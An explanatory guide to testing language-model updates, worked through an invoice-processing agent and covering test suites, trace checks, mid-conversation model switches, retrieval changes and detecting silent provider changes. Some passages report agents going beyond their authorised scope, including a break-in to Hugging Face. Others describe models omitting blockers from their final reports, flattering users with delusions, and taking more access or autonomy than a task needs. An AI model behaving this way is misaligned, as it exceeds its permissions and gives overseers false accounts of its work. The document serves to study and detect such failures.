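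Each new failure then becomes a permanent test. If the clerk finds that the model overlooked a credit, the developers store the email with the correct record and run it at every later update. But a suite made only of the old model's failures makes the new model look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the old model got 200 wrong, and the new one corrected 80 of those. Accuracy on those 200 would rise from 0% to 40%, but the suite would include none of the 60 emails that only the new model got wrong. The company therefore also needs to test ordinary emails that its present model handles well.

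A list of known failures also leaves out any that nobody noticed, so the company should read a random sample of real emails and records as well. *AI Evals*, a guide based on questions from courses for engineers and product managers, recommends reviewing about 100 varied examples of real use and continuing until new examples reveal no new kinds of failure. This works well for common problems, but a failure that affects one email in a thousand has a 90% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100.

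The Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, gives a rough idea of how much a random sample has missed:

chance that the next email is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / emails read

If the clerk sorts 300 emails into kinds and six of the kinds contain only one email each, the chance that the next email is of a kind she hasn't seen is about 6 in 300, or 2%. At 200 emails a day, that is roughly four a day. The estimate depends on how finely she sorts the emails, but it is more informative than a feeling that nothing new is turning up.

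OpenAI samples real use on a far larger scale. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next response, and counts how often unwanted behaviour appears. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations across models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. In the GPT-5.4 study, when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

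The main drawback of using real conversations is that it reduces privacy. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. These people may differ from other users. For researchers without access to such data, OpenAI proposes WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations whose participants agreed to their release. Those conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they may not reflect how people use models now.

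Removing private details can also spoil a test. The supplier emails contain names, bank account numbers and disputes, which the company may have to disguise before it stores the emails for years. If the software that disguises amounts turns "4.500,00" into "1234.00", the stored email no longer tests whether a model can read numbers in German format.

### Grouping cases by risk

A random sample of emails contains few of the most dangerous ones. If 1% of emails announce new bank details, a sample of 400 will contain about four. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that safety tests should group cases by consequence as well as frequency. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) similarly recommends extensive tests for high-consequence behaviour and lighter ones for the rest. Neither paper tests its advice in an experiment, but the arithmetic above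 supports it.

Suppose the company tests 100 emails that announce new bank details and 300 others. It can still estimate accuracy on ordinary traffic by weighting each group:

overall accuracy = Σ (group's share of traffic × accuracy in that group)

If the model gets 90% of the first group right and 98% of the second, its overall accuracy is 97.9% (0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 98%), but it makes ten payments that R1 forbids. A random sample with only four emails from the first group would have a 66% chance of containing none of these errors.

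The disadvantage is that rare cases take time to collect. At two such emails a day, the company would need 50 working days to collect 100. It could write artificial ones sooner, but its staff might not think of all the ways suppliers word the news.

### A frozen set and a fresh one

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects recent changes in the input. With the permanent set, the company can compare a new model with one it tested two years ago. Zhou suggests filling the permanent set with core tasks and past failures and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change.

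Over time, developers tend to fit their prompts to the frozen test set. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 200 emails, and each prompt would be 95% accurate in live use. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 98% by luck. The developers will probably choose that prompt, but it will still be 95% accurate on new emails. Testing it on a fresh set would reveal the difference.

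Even with fresh sets, the company should run both models on the same emails instead of comparing December's score with November's. Someone also has to label each email with the correct answer, which at three minutes per email takes the clerk five hours a month for 100 emails. Zhou warns that needing experts can become a bottleneck, and suggests turning each review session into several permanent test cases.

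A frozen test set also becomes less useful for comparing models. Anthropic points out that as models improve, cases that used to separate good models from bad ones stop doing so, and the company has to add new cases from its monitoring of live use.

The guides recommend different pass rates, but for tests with different purposes. *AI Evals* warns that a 100% pass rate probably means the tests are too easy, and suggests that 70% might be more meaningful. Difficult cases like these help a developer choose between two prompts. Anthropic expects regression tests to pass nearly 100% of the time, because their easier cases are there to guard against losing something that already works.

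*AI Evals* reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time in its authors' projects, with most of the effort going into understanding failures. A company with a few hundred suppliers may reasonably do less, provided it focuses on the most damaging mistakes.

### Testing the version that people use

Even good test cases can miss a problem if they run on a different version of the product from the one customers use. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, drew many complaints in the autumn of 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that OpenAI responded by moving all its staff to the same set-up as outside customers. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that change how the program behaves, and planned to remove another 80. Sixty independent on-off switches have about 10¹⁸ combinations, which is too many to test.

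A drawback of using the public version is that staff don't try out unreleased features. They may still miss some faults, as Claude Code's hidden bug showed. Testers also need to reproduce the conditions of real use.

The supplier company can do this by sending test emails through its usual program with the payment step switched off. The test requests should set the same options as live requests and leave the same ones unset, so that a changed default affects both. The tests should include a thread that resumes after a week and an attachment that won't open, and some should run at the busiest time of the month.

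### User reports and expert impressions

After its bugs in 2025, Anthropic concluded that it needed continuous feedback from users as well as evaluations and monitoring. In 2026, it said that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the faults in Claude Code. Users combine tasks, settings and habits in ways that no company would think to test, so some faults will probably always reach them before the company finds them.

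However, public incident reports make this look more common than it is. Companies usually publish them because users have complained. They have less reason to write about a fault that a test caught before release, and can't write about one that nobody noticed.

Many complaints can also come from several small faults rather than one serious one. Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. A group of engineers spent a week working only on this problem, and Tibo reports that they found several smaller causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when Codex compacted a conversation several times. A bug in constrained decoding could make the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun connecting Codex to more tools, which may have worsened results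 even where the model was the same.

The investigation didn't report every fault that existed at the time. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch describes one that first reached customers on 1 October. Codex removed settings that some programs needed to find their faster maths libraries. The programs still worked, but one test took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Over the next three months, general complaints that Codex was slow didn't lead anyone to this cause. On 8 January 2026, johnzfitch sent OpenAI the cause, steps to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

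A company can make reports more useful by recording what the user was doing. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to a particular conversation and the hardware that processed it. For the supplier company, a useful report would include the email, the record, the model's name and settings, and the clerk's correction.

Users can also collect evidence systematically. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. This fits the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

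Better records don't remove the bias in who complains. Suppliers are more likely to write to the company when they are paid too little than when they are paid too much. A model that holds too many ordinary invoices will therefore probably attract more complaints than one that overlooks credits and overpays, even if the overpayments cost more. Where nobody reads the output, complaints may come late or not at all. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who said that drops in quality are obvious in interactive use but silent in automated pipelines "until 3 tasks downstream".

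Expert impressions are available earlier, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them. The unease of OpenAI's testers seems important in hindsight, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose 4 of 20 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 3 of the bad ones and 4 of the 16 good ones. They would be right about 3 of the 7 updates that worried them. That is too often to ignore, but rejecting all 7 would block 4 good updates to stop 3 bad ones.

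A vague impression is most useful as a reason to run a specific test. OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples, written similar prompts and counted how often the old and new versions flattered the user. If the clerk feels a new model is careless with credits, the company can run 50 emails that mention credits through the old and new models before deciding whether to switch.

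## Workflows with several steps

Each of the supplier company's tests gives the model one email and checks one record. Many companies now let a model work through a job in several steps. Suppose the supplier company turns its model into an agent by giving it tools. To process Brandt's email, the agent might open the attached invoice, look up the purchase order, search older emails for agreed terms, compare the bank details with those on file, write the record and leave the clerk a short report. An update can change any of these steps, even if the record stays the same.

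### The result and the path to it

The outcome is what the agent hands over at the end, in this case the record. The path is everything it does on the way, including which tools it calls and in what order, what it asks permission to do, and how much time and money it spends. Agent software usually records the path in a log that engineers call a trace.

New models often take different steps to complete the same task. In simulated computer tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 72.6% instead of 65.7%. Astra also handles questions differently in Codex, where it can ask the user something and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it makes assumptions where that seems reasonable and waits only for consequential decisions. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and for most users it probably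 is, but a clerk who used the old agent's pauses to check its work would have fewer chances to do so.

Many changes of path are harmless. If the agent looks up the purchase order before opening the invoice instead of after, it reads the same two documents in a different order. The path matters even when the record is correct if a step has effects that the correct record doesn't undo, or if the record was correct only by luck.

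| Change in the path | Why it matters even if the record is right |
|---|---|
| The agent emails Brandt to ask for the new account number. | The email may come from a fraudster, so the company wants a clerk to phone. |
| It searches staff files for the contract. | Nobody gave it permission to read them. |
| It marks the invoice as approved, then checks the purchase order. | Another program may act on the approval in between. |
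| It no longer compares bank details. | The record is right only until a supplier's details change. |
| It makes 60 tool calls instead of 6. | The company pays for them, and the clerk waits longer. |

Checking only the outcome can favour the worse model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Breaking the rules may be the only way to finish some of these tasks, so a test that scored only finished tasks could have ranked Sol higher.

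### Twenty steps at 99%

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error makes the job fail, the chance of completing an *n*-step job is *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of twenty-step jobs. At 98%, it completes only 67%. To complete 99% of these jobs, it would have to get 99.95% of steps right.

A small decline is therefore easier to see in whole jobs than in single steps. By the earlier detection formula, a test of 200 single steps has about a 21% chance of catching a fall from 99% to 98% per step, while a test of 200 whole jobs has about a 96% chance. Those jobs contain 4,000 steps, and testing that many single steps would work about as well, but the clerk would have to check 4,000 answers instead of 200.

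Steps in real workflows are rarely independent, so the company can't work out the success rate of whole jobs from the success rate of steps. It has to run some whole jobs to measure it. For example, if an agent gets 98% of the steps right on average in twenty-step jobs, the share of jobs with no error could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors fall in the same job, to 98%, if all the errors fall in the same 2% of jobs.

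Agents also notice some of their errors and correct them. If an agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those errors, the chance of completing the job becomes:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))*ⁿ*

Suppose the old model makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors. It would complete 92% of twenty-step jobs. A new model that makes errors on 1.5% of steps but repairs only 30% of its errors would complete 81%. The new model would score better on tests of single steps, although it finishes fewer jobs. Recovering from errors can also hide a decline in a model's performance, as it did during Anthropic's serving faults in 2025.

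Other errors spread to later steps. If the agent reads 4,850 euros from the invoice and misses the credit, it may search for the right purchase order, compare it with the wrong amount and write the clerk a clear note about a discrepancy that doesn't exist. Each later step works properly on bad input, so a test that gives each step correct input won't show how the error spreads.

### Carrying links and tokens intact

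Some intermediate results allow no error. A download link may expire after a minute and contain a signature that becomes invalid if one character changes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use such links and access tokens unchanged and before they expire. (The "contract" is the set of conditions attached to the link, not a behavioural contract like the company's.) The study ran 38 models three times on each of 33 tasks, using simulated servers that had an artificial clock and checked every byte.

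In one task, an agent receives three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent can download all three if it starts with the link that expires first, but if it leaves that link until last, the link will have expired by the time the other two downloads finish at 16 seconds. In another task, the signed part of a link has 256 characters but the tool accepts only 200, so an agent that pastes it in sends a truncated link that the server rejects.

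The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs (77.8%). GPT-5.2 succeeded in 74, too small a difference to show which is better. Both models have had several successors since, so the best current score is probably higher. Someone testing an update will learn more from the comparison between successive GPT-5 models.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an extremely long link | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
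| Refresh a token before it expires | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Complete a job across several services | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Deal with tokens that are revoked in a chain | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All 33 tasks | 70 of 99 | 48 of 99 | 74 of 99 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, results got worse on 12 tasks, improved on three and stayed the same on 18. If each of the 15 changes had been equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the decline is probably real. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5 overall but worse on four tasks. On three of those four, the difference was only one run and may be due to chance.

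All three models share the same initial training, and Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the training OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 afterwards. They think it weakened habits such as waiting before a retry and copying text exactly. Of GPT-5.1's 51 failures, 25 involved a wrong value or an altered token, which fits this explanation. But they couldn't vary OpenAI's training to test the explanation, so it remains a guess.

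They also argue that more capable models can be worse at waiting when a server signals them to slow down. The evidence is thin. The text reports a 0.80 success rate for GPT-4o on that task, which is impossible with three runs. In the detailed results, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each succeeded once in three runs, and the next two models never did. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

The clearest evidence about recovery comes from two small Qwen 3.5 models. The 4-billion-parameter version made valid tool calls but stopped after one or two failed attempts and completed no runs. The 9-billion-parameter version switched to another tool when one failed, waited through scheduled maintenance and completed 56.6% of runs. A test of whether each tool call was valid would have missed most of this difference.

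Retrying failed jobs helped much less. Wang and colleagues repeated 42 of GPT-5.1's failed runs and got six successes with no hint, eight with a hint that named the type of failure and five with a misleading hint. They conclude that accurate hints help. However, a difference of two or three runs could easily be chance.

No model could carry a link of 8,192 characters through a long conversation. The paper suggests that the harness store such links and give the model a short name for each, which a program replaces with the full link when needed. The supplier company's payments program already does something similar by taking account numbers from its own files rather than from the model.

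### Checks on the trace

A company can write trace checks by hand, but it can also derive them from past runs. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, did this for agents that keep a library of skills, which are written instructions and helper programs that the agent revises as it learns. A revision that helps with a new task can break an old one. Their software reads up to 64 past runs of each skill, and a language model turns them into eight tests of three kinds. The supplier company could use the same kinds:

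| Kind | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The final answer | Brandt's record has "hold". |
| Trace | Something the agent must do on the way | The agent reads the bank details on file before it writes "pay". |
| Negative | A mistake from a failed run | The agent never asks for bank details by email. |

When the agent proposes a revision, the software runs the skill's tests. It accepts the revision if all of them pass and rejects it at once if more than half end in critical failures. Otherwise, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair the revision. The tests stay fixed during these attempts. With fixed tests, 9% of the revisions accepted after repair damaged old tasks, compared with 24% when the software wrote new tests to suit each revision.

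A trace check can detect a missing step even when the outcome checks pass. In one example, a skill searched for documents, removed duplicates and then ranked the rest. A revision installed a better ranking program but no longer removed duplicates. On searches that returned no duplicates, the answers were the same as before, so the outcome checks passed. The trace check failed because a required step was missing, and the agent restored it while keeping the better ranking program.

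Across three benchmarks and four ways of revising skills, the method raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points and lowered it on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5. Yi and colleagues also made 300 harmful and 300 harmless revisions to test the checks. The full set of checks missed 11% of the harmful revisions and wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for outcome checks alone. F1 combines the share of harmful revisions caught with the share of rejections that were justified, and a perfect score is 1.

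These results concern edits to skills while the model stays the same, and Yi and colleagues say that a change of model needs its own tests. A new model may do the same job using different steps, so checks that require the old steps will raise many false alarms. A check that the model reads the bank details before writing "pay" allows for a better sequence of steps, whereas a check for six specific calls in a fixed order doesn't.

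Trace checks also do worst on actions that can't be undone, where the path matters most. The F1 score fell to 0.61 for these actions because the tests run in a copy of the system that resets each time. A company can replace its email tool with one that only records what the agent tried to send, but it can't observe how a supplier would have reacted.

### A new model in an old conversation

The company may discuss one invoice with Brandt for weeks. If it updates the agent partway through, the new model continues from notes and replies that the old one wrote. Tests that start from a fresh email don't cover this case.

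Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of switching models during a conversation, using nine models from several providers. One model wrote every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the second model's result with its result when it wrote every reply itself. They tested each of the 72 possible switches on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

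The first benchmark asks ten questions about a passage and scores the last answer by its overlap with a reference. Sixteen of the 72 switches changed the score significantly, when chance would produce about four. Seven lowered it, by up to 4.5 points. The passage stayed in the conversation, so the second model could have checked it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes treat earlier answers as settled. Similarly, if the old agent has recorded 4,850 euros in its notes, the new one may keep that figure even though the email with the credit is still in the thread.

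The second benchmark adds new instructions over three turns and counts a success only if the model has followed all of them. Eighteen switches had a significant effect, and 16 of those were improvements. Most of the improvements occurred when a weaker model took over from another. The largest was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5 Nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gain is due to Sonnet, because the score also reflects how well the first model followed the earlier instructions. The largest loss was 7.6 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 Nano.

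Most of these pairs don't resemble an ordinary update, in which a newer model replaces an older one from the same provider. The closest case is the switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, which lowered the score by 1.5 points on the first benchmark and raised it by 1.0 on the second. Neither change was significant at the 5% level. Updates may therefore have little effect on open conversations, although the study replaced only the last turn.

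Khraishi and colleagues recommend testing a new model on stored conversations before switching. The supplier company could take 100 threads that the old agent handled, cut each one before the final reply and have the new model write that reply. It should also have the new model handle the same threads from the start, to tell whether errors come from the switch or from the model itself. If the new model makes errors only when it takes over partway, the company can let the old model finish its open threads, or give the new one the original emails without the old notes.

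### Replacing only the search component

The agent's model can stay the same while another part changes. Suppose the company replaces its keyword search of old emails with one that looks for similar meanings. *RAGFlip* tested this kind of change by replacing BM25, a standard keyword method, with each of three newer search programs on three sets of questions. It counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant passage.

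The new programs succeeded more often than BM25 in all 45 comparisons, but every comparison also had negative flips. When the search returned only one passage, the new programs lost 8.6% to 37.5% of BM25's successes. With ten passages, they lost 1.9% to 12.4%. On one set of 3,452 questions, E5 raised the number of successes from 1,600 to 2,959 but lost 63 of BM25's.

Losses were more common when a question needed several documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one passage, the new programs failed on about 2% of the questions where BM25 succeeded, if finding any relevant passage counted as success. If the search had to find all of them, the new programs failed on 12% to 17%. The company's agent may have the same difficulty if Brandt agreed the credit in one email and the payment terms in another.

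The study then gave the passages to a 7-billion-parameter model and checked its answers on HotpotQA. Only 15% to 21% of the lost searches turned a right answer into a wrong one, because in most of the other cases the model had already been wrong with BM25's passages. Where it had been right, losing the passage made it wrong in 24 of 24 cases for one program, 33 of 35 for another and 19 of 20 for the third.

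A weak model can therefore hide damage to the search component. Suppose the company tests the new search with its present model, sees little harm and later installs a stronger model. The stronger model might have answered many of the questions the weaker one got wrong, but the new search no longer finds the passages it needs. The numbers come from one small model and one set of questions, so a company would have to measure its own losses. If it plans to replace both the search and the model, it should test all four combinations of old and new.

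The company could also keep the old search and give the model the results of both searches. This preserves every passage that BM25 found, but the model may have to read twenty passages instead of ten. Merging the two lists and keeping the best ten had mixed results. For a program called BGE, merging cut the lost searches on HotpotQA from 143 to 24 and raised the net gain from 604 to 677. On the set of 3,452 questions, it cut the lost searches from 97 to 23 but lowered the net gain from 1,177 to 873.

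### Obstacles missing from the final report

Many jobs end with a report, and an update can change what the agent leaves out of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, says that in two tests the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. However, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

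OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section headed "Blocker Deception". For the supplier company, it makes little difference whether the model deceives anyone or just leaves something out. Suppose the invoice attached to an ordinary-looking email doesn't open. The old agent reports this and holds the payment, as R3 requires. The new one uses only the text of the email, writes "Invoice processed, 4,500 euros due on 12 December" and records "pay". If the unread invoice gave new bank details, the money goes to the wrong account.

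The next step can't detect the omission, because the report contains the same sentence it would if the job had met no obstacles. The payments program receives five valid fields. If another model summarizes the day's 200 reports for the finance manager, it can't include what this report left out. Even a careful clerk would have to open the attachment to find the omission, and nothing in the report would prompt her to do so.

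Overall accuracy may barely change when an update makes an agent worse at reporting failures. Suppose 5% of emails have an attachment that won't open, and after an update the agent fails to report 10% of these instead of 2%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which a test on 1,000 ordinary emails would probably miss. At 200 emails a day, unreported failures rise from about one a week to one a day.

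A better test creates the obstacles on purpose. The company can damage an attachment, remove a purchase order or switch off the supplier database, then count how often each model mentions the problem and holds the payment. The test should also include the same emails with nothing wrong, because a model that reports problems that don't exist would give the clerk needless work.

OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A company that uses the same models in its own harness won't have those instructions unless it writes them, so results from Codex may not apply to it.

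For payments, the trace is the safest source of information. When an attachment fails to open, the harness logs an error regardless of what the model later writes. A few lines of code can check for that error and change "pay" to "hold". The harness can also add a field to the record listing the files that the agent opened. The model shouldn't fill in this field, since it could leave out the failure there too.

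## Detecting changes the provider has not announced

When a provider announces a new model, the company can run its stored emails through both versions before it switches. If the provider updates a model without notice, the company doesn't know to run those tests, and the old version may be gone by the time anyone suspects a change. The company therefore needs a check that is cheap enough to run all the time.

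### Same model or same behaviour

A check for unannounced changes could test whether the company is still reaching the same model as yesterday, or whether the model still does what the workflow needs. Either can be true without the other.

A workflow can fail even when the model has not changed. In August 2025, serving faults degraded some of Claude's answers without any change to its weights. The cause can also lie outside the provider's systems. For example, a Swiss supplier may start writing amounts as 4'500.00, with an apostrophe that the model has never read reliably.

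The model can also change without harming the workflow. A provider might install a compressed copy that words its summaries differently but gets every record right. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately created a similar case by training one copy of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct medical advice and another on advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. Both copies answered questions about whether they would take more money, access or autonomy than a task required. With reasoning switched on, the second copy declined only 1.2 percentage points less often than the first, a difference well within chance. With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 points less often. On this measure, the changed weights would therefore harm a customer's workflow only if reasoning was switched off.

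Suppliers care only whether behaviour is preserved, but testing whether the model is the same takes much less work. A tester can see that the answers to a prompt have changed without knowing the right answer, and the prompt doesn't need to relate to invoices.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test identity with a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source. The customer sends the same prompts several times to each of two sources and collects the answers. The sources can be one provider on two dates, or a provider and a copy of the model that the customer runs itself. If the models are the same, an answer from one source should resemble an answer from the other as much as two answers from a single source resemble each other. The test measures any shortfall:

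distance = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

Here *A* is the average similarity between two answers from the first source, *B* is the same for the second source, and *C* is the average similarity between one answer from each. Suppose the old model answers "hold" to an email 90% of the time and the new one 60%, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers match 82% of the time if both come from the old model, 52% if both come from the new one, and 58% if one comes from each. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For identical models, it would average zero. Exact matches are rare in longer texts, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

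Small samples will differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the customer can mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the customer can reject, at the 1% significance level, the hypothesis that the models are the same. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked versions of open-weight models.

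In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with the original. Eleven endpoints differed from the published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, although the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication. The companies have since replaced most of these models, so the results don't show which companies' endpoints differ now.

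The same study shows why a changed model needn't be worse. On a programming test, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Several pairs gave very different answers but had similar accuracies, often because both versions failed nearly every problem in different ways.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Collecting enough text to run this test every hour is expensive, mainly because sampled tokens give little information about the probabilities behind them. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a token from 40% to 39%. A customer who sees only the sampled tokens would need about 37,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the interface returns the probability, a few requests may be enough.

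Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this shortcut. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers vary slightly between requests for the reasons that make text vary at temperature zero, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results for each token. They then compare two periods:

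*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability in period 1 − mean log-probability in period 2|

If a token is listed in some replies but is too unlikely to be listed in others, they give it the lowest value listed in each reply that omits it. To get a p-value, they mix the requests from both periods and split them at random, as in the test on text.

To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, some with as little as one training step on one conversation. They scored each method by the chance that an altered version looked more different from the original than an unaltered copy did, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 and the test from *Model Equality Testing* scored 0.67. A set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.88, and its difference from log-probability tracking may be due to chance. At GPT-4.1's prices,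 hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, which sends the letter "x", $146 with the 25 prompts from *Model Equality Testing*, and $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. A test run every hour at the usual 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

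That figure probably leaves out many small changes. An *S* of 1 means that token probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live monitoring was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. This is compatible with up to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year, by the same reasoning as for a run of tests without failures.

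A customer can use this method only where the provider returns probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't. Providers can also block the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests.

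### When the interface hides the probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes without token probabilities. At temperature zero, most prompts get the same first token every time, even after a small change to the weights. But if two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, rounding differences between runs will produce sometimes one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model can break the tie, and then one of them stops appearing.

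The customer finds these prompts by trial and error, sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer. The researchers sent each prompt they kept 50 times to record its normal mix of answers, and then sent five such prompts three times each at every check. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time, but it will do so on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

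On altered open-weight models, this method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The test in *Model Equality Testing* scored 0.88 at best and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog: on 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. The entry confirms that the method detected a real change, but customers could already have learned of it from the changelog.

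Near-ties are informative only at a temperature close to zero, which some of the newest models don't allow. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. In both cases, the company can only compare ordinary text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) distinguished older models by features such as range of vocabulary and emotional tone, using thousands of generated reviews and news items. The free-text summaries would suit this better than the supplier records, for which two quite different models should both return 4,500 euros every time.

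A provider could also recognise the odd-looking prompts and send them to the genuine model while everyone else gets a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending ordinary user questions, once each. They generate many answers to each question on their own copy of the model, then rank the provider's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks over many questions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The method needs a trusted local copy, so it works only for open-weight models.

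### Changes behind an unchanged name

These methods matter because a fixed model name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, as Anthropic's promise about the weights doesn't cover its serving software. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) compared answers from June and August 2026 under the same model name, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refers to a snapshot. Huang put moral dilemmas to the model in many equivalent forms, for example by swapping "approve" for "oppose" or reversing the order of the options.

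At low reasoning effort, the model wrote out some reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. With reasoning switched off in both months, the influence of the order of the options fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the influence of swapping the verb stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about animals that it had answered before. A single overall score could easily have missed a change that affected one measure but not another.

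The refusals and the missing reasoning are hard to attribute to chance. The halved order effect is less certain because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found a fall of 41% to 48%. Huang collected both sets of data through a command-line program that adds text to each request, but checked that this text had stayed the same apart from dates and version numbers. The data don't show which part of the service changed, and they are consistent with Anthropic's promise about the weights.

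A larger reversal occurred under the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a model play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. The researchers compared their early October 2025 results with an earlier benchmark run on the same 14 prompts in mid-August. In August, the alias had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, it showed more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a similar factor.

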